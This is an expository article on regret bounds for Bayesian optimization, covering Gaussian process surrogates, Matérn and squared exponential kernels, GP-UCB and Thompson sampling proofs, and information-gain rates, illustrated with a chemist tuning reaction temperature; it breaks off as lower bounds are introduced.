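# Regret bounds in Bayesian optimization and what they assume about the surrogate model

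## How Bayesian optimization works and what regret measures

Bayesian optimization finds the maximum of an unknown function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the evaluations made so far and uses the model to choose the next one. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018), the method works best on functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 inputs, and it tolerates random noise in the results. The survey *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) traces the method to Harold Kushner's work on one-dimensional problems and reports that it became popular in engineering after Jones and colleagues introduced Efficient Global Optimization. Guarantees on how fast it works came later, when Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved the first regret bounds of the kind discussed here in *Gaussian Process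 Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. These bounds limit the total loss from all the poor choices made during the search.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the reaction temperature with the highest yield. Each run takes a day, and two runs at the same temperature give slightly different yields. She has no formula for the yield and doesn't know its slope, so she can only pick a temperature x, run the reaction and record y = f(x) + noise, where f, the objective, is the true average yield. Each run is called a query. Between queries she consults a surrogate, a statistical model of f that is quick to compute and gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every temperature, even those she hasn't tried.

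### The surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over whole functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Two ingredients fix it: a mean function, which theorists normally set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. If k is large for 60 °C and 62 °C, a good yield at one is evidence of a good yield at the other. Before any data this distribution is the prior. Conditioning it on the results gives the posterior, which is again a GP, with a mean and variance that ordinary matrix algebra delivers:

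μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the list of the t results, k_t(x) is the list of covariances between x and the t queried points, and K_t is the matrix of covariances among those points. I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance. The posterior mean μ is a weighted sum of the results. The posterior variance σ² is the prior variance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the queries.

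Suppose the chemist measures yield relative to a typical run, in units that make the prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. She tries 60 °C and observes 1.0. With only one observation, every matrix in the formulas is a single number, so at 60 °C they give μ = 1 × (1 + 0.25)⁻¹ × 1.0 = 0.8 and σ² = 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, which makes σ = 0.447. The estimate is below 1.0 because noise may account for part of the observed yield. At a temperature whose correlation with 60 °C is 0.5, the same formulas give μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.894. At temperatures far from 60 °C, where the correlation is essentially zero, μ and σ keep their prior values of 0 and 1.

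The observed values appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ. If the chemist had observed 10.0, about nine standard deviations from what the prior predicts, the posterior mean would be 8.0 and σ would still be 0.447. With the kernel and noise variance fixed, σ depends only on where the queries were, so it measures uncertainty assuming the model is right.

### Two standard kernels

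The kernel therefore carries most of the assumptions, and the theory concentrates on two families. Both depend only on the distance r between two points. The squared exponential kernel is

k(r) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

and the Matérn kernel is

k(r) = (2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)) · s^ν · J_ν(s), with s = √(2ν) · r/ℓ,

where Γ is the gamma function and J_ν a modified Bessel function of the second kind. The general Matérn formula looks forbidding, but it collapses to simple expressions at the values of ν that people mostly use.

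The length-scale ℓ sets how far from a tested point its result remains informative. With ℓ = 10 °C under the squared exponential kernel, temperatures about 12 °C apart have the correlation of 0.5 in the example above. With ℓ = 100 °C, one run would inform the estimate over the chemist's whole range. The smoothness ν controls how jagged the function may be at very short distances. As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential.

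| Kernel | Formula | Correlation at r = 0.1ℓ | Correlation at r = ℓ | Typical functions drawn from the GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | exp(−r/ℓ) | 0.905 | 0.368 | continuous but jagged, with no slope almost anywhere |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | 0.987 | 0.483 | once differentiable |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | 0.992 | 0.524 | twice differentiable |
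| Squared exponential | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | 0.995 | 0.607 | infinitely differentiable |

The roughness comes from how quickly the correlation falls over short distances, as the column for r = 0.1ℓ shows. At that distance, the correlation has dropped by almost 10% under ν = 1/2, compared with 0.5% under the squared exponential.

### Choosing the next query

An obvious rule is to query wherever μ is highest. In the example that means 60 °C again, and after another good result 60 °C once more. As Srinivas and colleagues note, such a rule commits itself before it has explored enough, and it often ends up on a minor peak. Querying wherever σ is largest has the opposite fault, since it maps the whole range carefully, including the parts that are plainly bad. Their algorithm, GP-UCB (the letters stand for upper confidence bound), adds the two quantities together. It takes a kernel, a noise variance and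 a sequence of confidence widths β_1, β_2, and so on, and in each round t it does the following:

1. Compute μ_{t−1}(x) and σ_{t−1}(x) from all the results so far.
2. Choose the x_t that maximizes μ_{t−1}(x) + √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x).
3. Query the objective at x_t and record y_t.
4. Add the pair (x_t, y_t) to the data and go to the next round.

The score in step 2 is an optimistic estimate of f(x), the highest value it could plausibly have. How optimistic the estimate is depends on √β_t, as the chemist's three candidate temperatures show.

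| Candidate after one run | μ | σ | Score, √β = 0.5 | Score, √β = 2 | Score, √β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C again | 0.8 | 0.447 | **1.02** | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Correlation 0.5 with 60 °C | 0.4 | 0.894 | 0.85 | **2.19** | 3.98 |
| Far away | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | **4.00** |

With a small width, the algorithm repeats the known good setting; with a moderate one, it tries a nearby setting; and with a large one, it tries a setting in a new region. Step 2 is itself an optimization problem, often with many local peaks, and the theorems assume that the algorithm solves it exactly. In practice, a computer searches the surrogate as thoroughly as it can, which takes little time compared with a day in the laboratory.

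Thompson sampling and expected improvement are well-known alternatives to GP-UCB. Thompson sampling draws one function at random from the posterior and queries the point where that function is highest. Expected improvement, which Mockus devised, queries the point with the largest expected gain over the best value observed so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Sensible rules often perform similarly. When Srinivas and colleagues searched for the warmest spot among 46 temperature sensors in an office building, GP-UCB and expected improvement clearly beat the rules that used only the mean or only the variance, and did not differ significantly from each other. GP-UCB stood out at the time because it had a proven regret bound.

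### Regret

Write f_max for the highest value the objective takes anywhere. A query at x_t costs the instantaneous regret r_t = f_max − f(x_t), the yield lost that day by not running at the best temperature. The cumulative regret is the total over T rounds:

R_T = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

The chemist cannot compute this number, because she knows neither f_max nor the noise-free f(x_t). Analysts instead try to prove that it cannot exceed some function of T.

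The growth rate of regret matters more than its size. Suppose a rule settles permanently on a temperature whose yield is 0.1 below the best. Its regret R_T then grows by 0.1 a day, and its average regret R_T/T approaches 0.1. If R_T is instead at most 2√T, the average regret is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 400, and it tends to zero. Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" when R_T grows more slowly than T, so that R_T/T tends to zero, even though the total regret may still grow without limit.

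Often, though, a few bad batches don't matter as long as the final recipe is good. In this case the relevant measure is simple regret, which is f_max minus the value at the one point recommended at the end. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods for tuning learning algorithms, lists several ways to pick that point: the tried point with the best observed result, the tried point with the best surrogate prediction, or the point with the best surrogate prediction anywhere. When results are noisy, the first method may choose a point whose measured result was high by chance.

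A bound on cumulative regret also bounds simple regret. If the cumulative regret after T queries is R_T, the best query falls short of the optimum by at most R_T/T, because it is at least as good as the average query. Noise may hide which query was best, but recommending one of the T points uniformly at random gives an expected simple regret of exactly R_T/T. Low simple regret, however, does not guarantee low cumulative regret. A chemist could spend 29 days testing temperatures across the whole range and recommend an excellent one on day 30, but the poor temperatures tested along the way would make the cumulative regret high.

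### Two settings for the theorems

No algorithm can guarantee low regret for every possible f, because the peak could be a spike between two queried temperatures. Every theorem therefore needs an assumption that relates the values at unqueried points to those at queried ones. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) distinguishes two ways to make this assumption.

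In the Bayesian setting, f is a random draw from the same GP that the algorithm uses as its prior. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) describes the standard assumptions: the kernel, its length-scale and smoothness, and the noise variance are known, and the noise is Gaussian and independent across rounds. A typical theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the draw of f and the noise. The bound may fail for some functions, provided they are rare under the prior.

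In the frequentist setting, f is a fixed function rather than a random draw, and it is assumed to lie in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel with norm at most B. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of kernel "bumps", f(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j). Functions that reach large values or change abruptly have large norms. With k(x, x) = 1, a function of norm B never exceeds B in absolute value. To go from +1 to −1 between two temperatures with correlation 0.5, a function needs a norm of at least 2. If the correlation is 0.99, it needs a norm of at least 14.1. Under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 10 °C, that correlation corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 degrees.

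A frequentist theorem covers every function within the norm bound, and its probability is over the noise alone. Srinivas and colleagues allow non-Gaussian noise, as long as it is bounded and has mean zero given the past. The algorithm still computes μ and σ as if f came from a GP, but the theorem does not assume that it did.

When the RKHS has infinite dimension, as it does for both standard kernels, a draw from the GP lies outside it with probability one, so the frequentist setting is not more general than the Bayesian one. Any function in the RKHS can be written as a combination Σ a_i e_i of basis functions with norm 1, where the later ones typically wiggle faster, and its squared norm is Σ a_i². For this sum to be finite, the coefficients must shrink towards zero. A draw from the GP has the same expansion, but each a_i is an independent standard normal number, so the coefficients do not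 shrink. The expected squared norm of the first m terms is m, which grows without limit as more terms are added. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, caution that this calculation is only a heuristic, but the conclusion is a theorem.

How far a Gaussian process's draws fall outside the RKHS depends on the kernel. For the squared exponential, the draws are infinitely differentiable and belong to spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS. For a Matérn kernel, the draws are d/2 less smooth than the functions in the RKHS, where d is the number of settings to tune, so the gap widens as d grows. Kanagawa and colleagues give the exact condition for a draw with smoothness ν to fall in the RKHS of a rougher Matérn kernel with smoothness ν′, which is ν > ν′ + d/2. If ν = 5/2, any ν′ below 3/2 satisfies this with two settings, but no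 positive ν′ does with six. Choosing a different kernel doesn't always help. *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?* (Steinwart, 2024) shows that in many cases no RKHS contains almost all of a process's draws.

So neither kind of theorem implies the other. A frequentist bound does not apply to functions with infinite norm, and a Bayesian prior with such a kernel produces only those functions. A Bayesian bound may fail on a set of functions with small prior probability. The entire RKHS has prior probability zero, so the bound may fail on all of it.

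The same μ and σ can still be used in both settings because σ also has a meaning that involves no randomness. Kanagawa and colleagues show that if the observations are exact, σ(x) equals the largest error in μ(x) over all functions of norm 1 in the RKHS. For a function f of norm at most B, the error is then at most B·σ(x), so f(x) must lie between μ(x) − Bσ(x) and μ(x) + Bσ(x). If the observations are noisy, this is no longer guaranteed, and the interval has to be wider to contain f(x) with high probability.

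## Why searching an uncertain surrogate can still have low regret

GP-UCB queries the point with the highest score, μ(x) + √β_t·σ(x). A score can be high because the objective is high there or because the surrogate is wrong, and searching an imperfect estimate for its maximum tends to find points where the estimate is too high. The chemist may therefore try temperatures that look good only in the model, but Srinivas and colleagues proved that she loses little this way as long as her intervals contain the true yields and she runs the temperatures the rule picks.

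Dorard and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search*, call the principle behind the rule "optimism in the face of uncertainty". If the chosen option is as good as its score, choosing it adds no regret. If it is worse, observing the result lowers its score. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, describe the same process as steering an algorithm towards poorly understood actions, whose results are informative.

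### How an overestimate corrects itself

Suppose the chemist's temperatures are so far apart that a result at one carries no information about the others. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance 0.25, as before. Set √β = 3 and assume that every true yield stays within 3σ of its estimate for the whole run. After n queries at a temperature, the posterior formulas reduce to

μ = (sum of the n results) / (n + 0.25) and σ = 1/√(1 + 4n).

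The best temperature has a true yield of 1, and 90 °C has a true yield of 0. By luck, the first run at 90 °C returns 1.5. Every later run there returns 0.

| Runs at 90 °C | μ | σ | Score μ + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.447 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.277 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.243 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.218 | 0.94 |

The score of the best temperature never falls below 1, because its interval contains its true yield. So the rule does not choose 90 °C again after five runs. The lucky first result made the surrogate overestimate the yield at 90 °C, which led to more runs there, and those runs corrected the estimate.

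With worse luck the mistake lasts longer, but only up to a limit. The estimate can be at most 3σ above the true yield, so the score can be at most 6σ above it. If a temperature's true yield is 1 below the best, the rule can choose it only while 6σ ≥ 1, which means 1 + 4n ≤ 36, or n ≤ 8.75. The chemist can therefore return to that temperature after eight earlier queries but not after nine, so she queries it at most nine times. Reaching nine is very unlikely, because the first eight results would have to average about 0.49 too high, which is 2.8 standard deviations for an average of eight runs.

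Smaller gaps take longer to detect. A temperature 0.5 below the best can receive 36 queries, for a total regret of 18, and one 0.1 below the best can receive 900, for a total regret of 90. In general, a temperature with gap Δ can receive about 9/Δ² queries, for a total regret of about 9/Δ. But very small gaps add little regret in a short run, because the regret from T rounds at a gap of Δ is at most ΔT. The gap with the most regret over T rounds is therefore about 3/√T, and that regret is about 3√T. This agrees with the known results that Dorard and Shawe-Taylor report for independent options, where the regret of upper-confidence rules grows like log T when the gaps are fixed, and like √T whatever the gaps are. The logarithm appears because the width has to grow slowly with T, whereas here it stays at 3.

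Underestimates are more dangerous because nothing corrects them. Suppose the best temperature had a score of only 0.8 after an unlucky run, and another temperature had a true yield of 0.9. The chemist could settle on the second temperature and never rerun the first, so she would never collect the result that shows her mistake. The proof excludes this case by requiring the upper end of the interval at the best point to be at or above the true value.

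### The proof in four steps

The general argument replaces the count for each temperature with a budget for the whole search, which allows the points to be correlated.

Step 1 shows that the confidence event holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the results so far, f(x) is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so the chance that it lies more than √β·σ(x) from μ(x) is at most e^(−β/2). The posterior is correct even though the chemist uses earlier results to pick temperatures, which would bias the estimates in many statistical methods. This is because once the results are fixed, so are the choices that GP-UCB made in response to them.

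The intervals must all hold at once, because the rule looks for extreme scores and the best point is unknown. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities over all points and rounds. With 20 temperatures and 30 days there are 600 intervals, and √β = 4.33 keeps the total chance of any failure below 5%. With a thousand times as many intervals, √β = 5.71 is enough. The exact formulas for β_t vary between theorems, but this slow logarithmic growth in β is typical of the Bayesian setting.

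Step 2 bounds the regret of a single round. Let x\* be the point where f reaches f_max. On the confidence event,

f_max ≤ μ(x\*) + √β_t·σ(x\*) ≤ μ(x_t) + √β_t·σ(x_t)

f(x_t) ≥ μ(x_t) − √β_t·σ(x_t)

The first inequality is the upper end of the interval at x\*. The second is the choice rule, since x_t has the highest score. The last line is the lower end of the interval at x_t. Subtracting it from the first line gives

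r_t ≤ 2√β_t·σ_{t−1}(x_t).

The right-hand side no longer contains the true function, so the chemist can compute this upper bound on her regret before she starts the day's run, even though she cannot compute the regret itself. The bound is large only if the surrogate is uncertain at the point she is about to test.

Step 3 shows that this uncertainty cannot remain high for ever. Write λ for the noise variance, as before. Before the query, the result y_t has variance σ² + λ, of which λ is noise, and so it carries ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ) of information about f. A query at an uncertain point is informative and a query at a familiar one isn't. The information gained over T rounds is the sum

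I_T = ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/λ).

To turn this into a bound on the variances, Srinivas and colleagues assume that the prior variance k(x, x) is at most 1, so that σ² never exceeds 1 either. On the range from 0 to 1, the curve ln(1 + σ²/λ) lies above the straight line between its endpoints, which means that σ² ≤ ln(1 + σ²/λ)/ln(1 + 1/λ). Adding up the rounds gives

Σ σ²_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ C·I_T ≤ C·γ_T, with C = 2/ln(1 + 1/λ).

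The maximum information gain γ_T is the most information that any T queries could reveal about f. With λ = 0.25, the constant C is 2/ln 5 = 1.24. In the example, the variances of the nine queries at one temperature add up to 1.60, and their information adds up to ½ ln 37 = 1.81. The inequality holds for these queries because 1.60 is less than 1.24 × 1.81 = 2.24.

Step 4 converts a limit on the sum of squares into a limit on the regret. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that if T numbers have squares that add up to S, the numbers themselves add up to at most √(TS), a total they reach when they are all equal. Since β_t never decreases, replacing every β_t with β_T gives

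R_T ≤ 2√β_T · Σ σ_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ 2√β_T · √(T·C·γ_T) = √(4C·β_T·γ_T·T).

The regret is therefore of order √(β_T γ_T T), and the average regret R_T/T tends to zero whenever β_T γ_T grows more slowly than T. How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel and the number of settings.

With infinitely many points, the kernel must correlate them for the bound to be useful. If they were independent, each round could query a new point with σ = 1, so the variances would add up to T. The information would also grow in proportion to T, and the bound would be 2√β_T·T, which guarantees nothing. When points are correlated, a query at one temperature also lowers σ at neighbouring temperatures, so uncertain points can become scarce.

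### How tight the bound is

The theorem describes how regret grows over long runs, and its constants are loose. For example, with 20 independent temperatures, λ = 0.25, δ = 5% and T = 1,000, the most informative plan runs each temperature 50 times. This gives γ_T = 53.0, and the union bound gives β = 25.8. The theorem then limits the regret to about 2,608, or 2.6 per round, which is higher than the roughly 1.9 per round a chemist would expect to lose by picking temperatures at random. After 100,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.42 per round.

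Part of the slack comes from replacing I_T with γ_T. The queries that reveal the most about f are spread over the whole range, whereas GP-UCB gradually concentrates its queries near the maximum. Iwazaki considers the extreme case in which all T queries fall on the best point. The information gained is then ½ ln(1 + T/λ), which is 4.1 for 1,000 rounds, compared with 53.0 for the evenly spread plan. He improves the bound by showing that the actual queries concentrate enough to make I_T much smaller than γ_T.

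We can also use the budget to extend the nine-query count to correlated points. By step 2, a round can lose Δ or more only if σ(x_t) is at least Δ/(2√β). If there are N such rounds, their variances sum to at least NΔ²/(4β) and at most C·γ_N, so N ≤ 4β·C·γ_N/Δ². This general formula is cruder than the direct count. For a single temperature whose value is 1 below the best, it allows about 140 queries instead of nine. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, use the same idea to study lenient regret, which excludes any loss smaller than a chosen tolerance. Their bounds on it are significantly lower than those for ordinary cumulative regret.

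### Continuous domains

A temperature can take any value in a range, and a union bound over infinitely many points is useless. Srinivas and colleagues get around this with a grid that exists only in the proof. In round t the grid is so fine that f changes by at most 1/t² between any point and its nearest grid point. They apply the union bound to the grid points, and separately to the points that the algorithm actually queries, which need not lie on the grid. The regret bound for one round becomes

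r_t ≤ 2√β_t·σ_{t−1}(x_t) + 1/t².

The extra terms add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the search runs. The total regret therefore satisfies R_T ≤ √(4C·β_T·γ_T·T) + π²/6.

The larger effect is on β_t, which grows because a finer grid has more points. Suppose the chemist's range is 100 °C wide and the yield never changes by more than 0.5 per degree. In round 10, the grid needs a point within 0.02 °C of every temperature, which takes 2,500 points. In round 100, it takes 250,000. The union bound makes β_t depend on the logarithm of the number of points, so the finer grid adds only 9.2 to β_t. With d settings instead of one, the number of points is raised to the power d, so the increase in β_t is d times as large.

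The argument works only if f has a limited slope. Srinivas and colleagues need a GP whose draws are very unlikely to have large derivatives, which they show holds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2. Of the Matérn kernels tabulated earlier, with ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2, only the last qualifies. They conjecture that no result of this form holds for ν = 1/2.

### Which step needs which assumption

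Only the confidence event, the first step, connects the surrogate to the true function. The other three steps use the choice rule and algebra on the surrogate's μ and σ. In the frequentist setting, where f is a fixed function with bounded norm, Srinivas and colleagues replace the first step with a harder argument and a wider interval, and leave the rest unchanged.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What can happen without it | Does Thompson sampling need it? |
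|---|---|---|---|
| Known kernel | Confidence event: f(x) really has the posterior distribution that the surrogate reports | The intervals miss f more often than β_t allows for | Yes |
| Known noise level | Confidence event: σ shrinks at the right speed | If λ is too small, σ shrinks faster than the error in μ | Yes |
| Valid width √β_t | Confidence event: all intervals hold at once | The score of the best point falls below f_max, and the rule abandons it | Only in the proof, in the Bayesian setting |
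| Exact maximization of the acquisition rule | Regret of one round: x_t scores at least as high as x\* | The shortfall in the score adds to the regret | Yes, for the function it draws |
| Honest answer from f at the chosen point x_t | Confidence event in later rounds, and the sum of variances | The surrogate keeps its error at x_t, and the rule can repeat the mistake | Yes |

If the surrogate assumes too little noise, its intervals will be too narrow. Suppose the chemist assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when the true value is 1. After nine queries at one temperature, the surrogate gives σ = 0.164, but the typical error in μ is about 0.33. An interval of three σ on each side is then half as wide as it should be, and it misses the true yield about 13% of the time instead of about 0.3%. She couldn't detect the problem from σ, because its formula doesn't include the results of her queries.

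For the same reason, the observation has to come from f at the point the rule chose. The formula lowers σ after any data entry, whatever its value or source. If the chemist logs a figure from a faulty simulator as the yield at 90 °C, σ at 90 °C falls as usual while μ moves towards the wrong number. If she stops running experiments, σ doesn't fall, so the rule picks the same temperature every day and any loss there recurs indefinitely.

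Exact maximization is the assumption most openly violated in practice, but the proof still works with small errors. If the search in round t finds a point whose score is within a_t of the maximum, the regret bound for that round becomes 2√β_t·σ_{t−1}(x_t) + a_t. A constant error of 0.01 would add 0.01·T to the total bound, so the average regret might never reach zero. An error that shrinks like a/√t adds at most 2a√T, which grows no faster than the rest of the bound. *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (2015) uses this condition and obtains the same rate as with exact maximization.

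In *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*, Kim, Liu and Chen (2025) prove that GP-UCB and Thompson sampling still have sublinear regret if the accumulated error in maximizing the acquisition function stays small enough. They apply this to random grid search, which scores a batch of random candidates and takes the best, and show that it is enough for the batch to grow in proportion to the round number t. An earlier analysis of Thompson sampling required about t^(2d) candidates for d settings, which is 10²⁴ for six settings in round 100.

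### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores through its random draw, so it has no width parameter to set, but it has a similar guarantee. If the posterior gives 60 °C a 30% chance of being the best temperature, the algorithm queries 60 °C with probability 30%. In general, given the results so far, its choice x_t has the same distribution as the unknown best point x\*.

Russo and Van Roy turned this match into a regret bound. Let U_t(x) = μ(x) + √β_t·σ(x) be the score that GP-UCB would have used. Since x_t and x\* have the same distribution, U_t has the same average at both, and the expected regret of a round splits into two parts:

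E[r_t] = E[f(x\*) − U_t(x\*)] + E[U_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

The first part is positive only when the interval at x\* fails to contain f(x\*), and with a suitable β_t its total over the run is small. The second part equals √β_t·E[σ(x_t)], because the average of f(x_t) given the data is μ(x_t). The variances then add up as before. The interval width appears only in the proof, where any valid width can be used. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) gives the resulting expected regret as order √(T·γ_T), up to logarithmic factors.

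Takeno and Iwazaki's analysis keeps the other assumptions in the table, namely that the kernel and noise variance are known, the noise is Gaussian, and the algorithm maximizes the sampled function exactly. It also assumes an exact draw from the posterior. In practice, programs can only approximate such a draw over a continuous domain, and the analysis does not account for that error.

Without a width parameter, the guarantee is weaker for unlucky runs. A bound on average regret limits the regret of a single run only through Markov's inequality, which gives a bound proportional to 1/δ for a failure probability δ. Takeno and Iwazaki improve this to 1/√δ by also bounding the average of R_T². Even so, cutting δ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by 10. For GP-UCB, the same change adds 9.2 to β.

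They also show that Thompson sampling cannot match GP-UCB's logarithmic dependence on δ in general. Their example has two points, with prior variance 1, correlation 0.5 and noise variance 1. Suppose the first point has an extraordinarily high value, at least 8.6 for a run of 100 rounds, and the second point's value is higher by at least 1. If the algorithm starts with the first point, the correlation of 0.5 leads it to estimate the second at only about half the first's value, roughly 4.3. Random draws from the posterior then almost never rank the second point higher, so the algorithm keeps querying the first and the underestimate again goes uncorrected. The usual protection against this is a width that grows with time.

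The probability of such a run is small. Takeno and Iwazaki prove that the regret is at least T/2 with probability at least c/T¹⁷ for some constant c, and they note that this does not necessarily mean the method is unstable in practice. Their result conflicts, however, with two 2025 papers by Bayrooti and colleagues, which claim a logarithmic dependence on δ for Thompson sampling. Takeno and Iwazaki suspect that those proofs apply a frequentist argument in the Bayesian setting without accounting for the randomness of f.

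For a fixed δ, the regret bound grows no faster with T than the bound for GP-UCB. Takeno and Iwazaki adapt the concentration argument to Thompson sampling and obtain regret of about √T under the squared exponential kernel and under Matérn kernels with ν > 2. The constants depend on the shape of the objective near its peak. Takeno and Iwazaki also bound the expected number of rounds whose regret exceeds a fixed tolerance. Under the squared exponential kernel, this number grows no faster than a power of log T.

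Thompson sampling relies heavily on its prior, since the match between x_t and x\* is exact only if the prior is right. Russo and Van Roy show that if the true prior makes no set of functions more than, say, five times as likely as the assumed prior does, the expected regret is at most five times the value calculated under the assumed prior. The factor is infinite if the objective comes from a set to which the assumed prior gives probability zero. For a GP with either standard kernel, the RKHS is such a set, so the bound is infinite in the frequentist setting. For that setting, Kim and colleagues analyse a version of Thompson sampling that multiplies the posterior standard deviation by a confidence width before drawing the function. The user has to choose that width correctly, as with GP-UCB.

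## How the kernel and the number of dimensions set the regret rate

The regret bound for GP-UCB is of order √(β_T·γ_T·T), where γ_T is the most information that T queries can give about f. The regret rate therefore depends on the upper bound on γ_T, which is determined by how smooth the kernel is and how many dimensions the search space has. A chemist who tunes ten settings instead of one may need thousands of times as many runs to reach the same average regret.

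### What T queries can reveal

Take any T points, and let K be the matrix of covariances among them and λ the noise variance. The information that the T results carry about f is

I_T = ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

which equals the round-by-round sum from the regret proof, and γ_T is its largest value over all choices of T points.

With λ = 0.25, the information gain from two runs at temperatures with correlation ρ is ½ ln(25 − 16ρ²). This is 1.61 if the temperatures are uncorrelated, 1.52 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.10 if the chemist uses the same temperature twice.

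For more runs, I_T is easier to understand through the eigenvalues of K. The determinant is a product over them, so I_T is the sum of ½ ln(1 + eigenvalue/λ). If k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues add up to T wherever the queries are. When all T queries fall on one point, one eigenvalue equals T and the rest are zero, so I_T is only ½ ln(1 + T/λ), or 4.1 for 1,000 runs. When the points are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and I_T is (T/2)·ln(1 + 1/λ), or 805 for the same number of runs.

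The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so a fixed total yields more information when spread evenly over many eigenvalues. Informative plans therefore spread their queries out. Iwazaki notes that always querying the point with the largest σ gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of γ_T. How close γ_T can come to the upper extreme depends on how many nearly uncorrelated points the kernel allows in the domain.

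### From eigenvalues to rates

Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, derive the growth of γ_T from the eigenvalues of the kernel itself. In terms of these eigenvalues κ_m, the expansion of a GP draw into basis functions reads

f(x) = Σ W_m·√κ_m·φ_m(x),

where the φ_m are fixed functions, the W_m are the standard normal weights, and the κ_m decrease with m, so later terms contribute less variance. The smoother the kernel, the faster the κ_m shrink.

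The proof cuts this sum after D terms. The first D terms form a linear model with D unknown weights, about which T queries can reveal at most (D/2)·ln(1 + T/(λD)). The remaining terms have a combined variance of at most δ_D at any point, where δ_D is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues after the D-th. One query can reveal at most δ_D/(2λ) about them. Adding the two parts gives, for kernels with k(x, x) ≤ 1,

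γ_T ≤ (D/2)·ln(1 + T/(λD)) + δ_D·T/(2λ).

The inequality holds for every D, so the analyst picks the D that minimizes the right-hand side. If D is too small, too much variance remains in the tail, and if D is too large, the bound includes too many weights.

For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, κ_m shrinks like m^(−(2ν+d)/d), so the tail after D terms shrinks like D^(−2ν/d). The two parts balance when D is about T^(d/(2ν+d)), and γ_T grows at the same rate, up to logarithms. For the squared exponential kernel, κ_m shrinks like exp(−m^(1/d)). The tail becomes negligible once D is of order ln^d T, and the logarithm in the first part raises the total to ln^(d+1) T. The argument works for any kernel whose eigenvalues decay at a known rate and whose functions φ_m stay bounded.

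D acts as the number of parameters that the data can determine, and Vakili and colleagues relate it to the effective dimension. With ν = 5/2 and two settings, T^(d/(2ν+d)) is about 7 for 1,000 queries and 52 for a million. With ten settings, it is 100 for 1,000 queries and 10,000 for a million, so most of the extra data is used to estimate detail that the smaller data set could not resolve.

The first bound for Matérn kernels, by Srinivas and colleagues, was much looser. At ν = 5/2, it allowed γ_T to grow like T^0.545 in two dimensions and T^0.957 in ten, while the newer bound lowers these exponents to 0.286 and 0.667. *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) reports that the newer proof has a flaw for Matérn kernels. Iwazaki's corrected version keeps the same power of T but has one more factor of ln T.

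Powers of ln T, which theorists usually treat as minor, can be very large when there are many settings. For the squared exponential kernel with ten settings, γ_T is of order ln^11 T, and ln^11(1,000) is about 1.7 billion. Yet a thousand queries can yield at most 805 units of information at λ = 0.25, whatever the kernel. Ignoring constants, ln^11 T stays above T until T reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷, and above the Matérn rate, T^(2/3), until about 10³⁰. So although the squared exponential kernel has the better rate on paper, with ten settings the rate alone is no use for judging any search that someone could actually run.

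### What every algorithm must lose

An upper bound on regret may be high because the algorithm is poor, the proof is crude, or the problem is hard. Scarlett and colleagues isolate the problem's difficulty by proving a lower bound that holds for any algorithm in the frequentist setting with norm bound B, even one that knows the kernel exactly.

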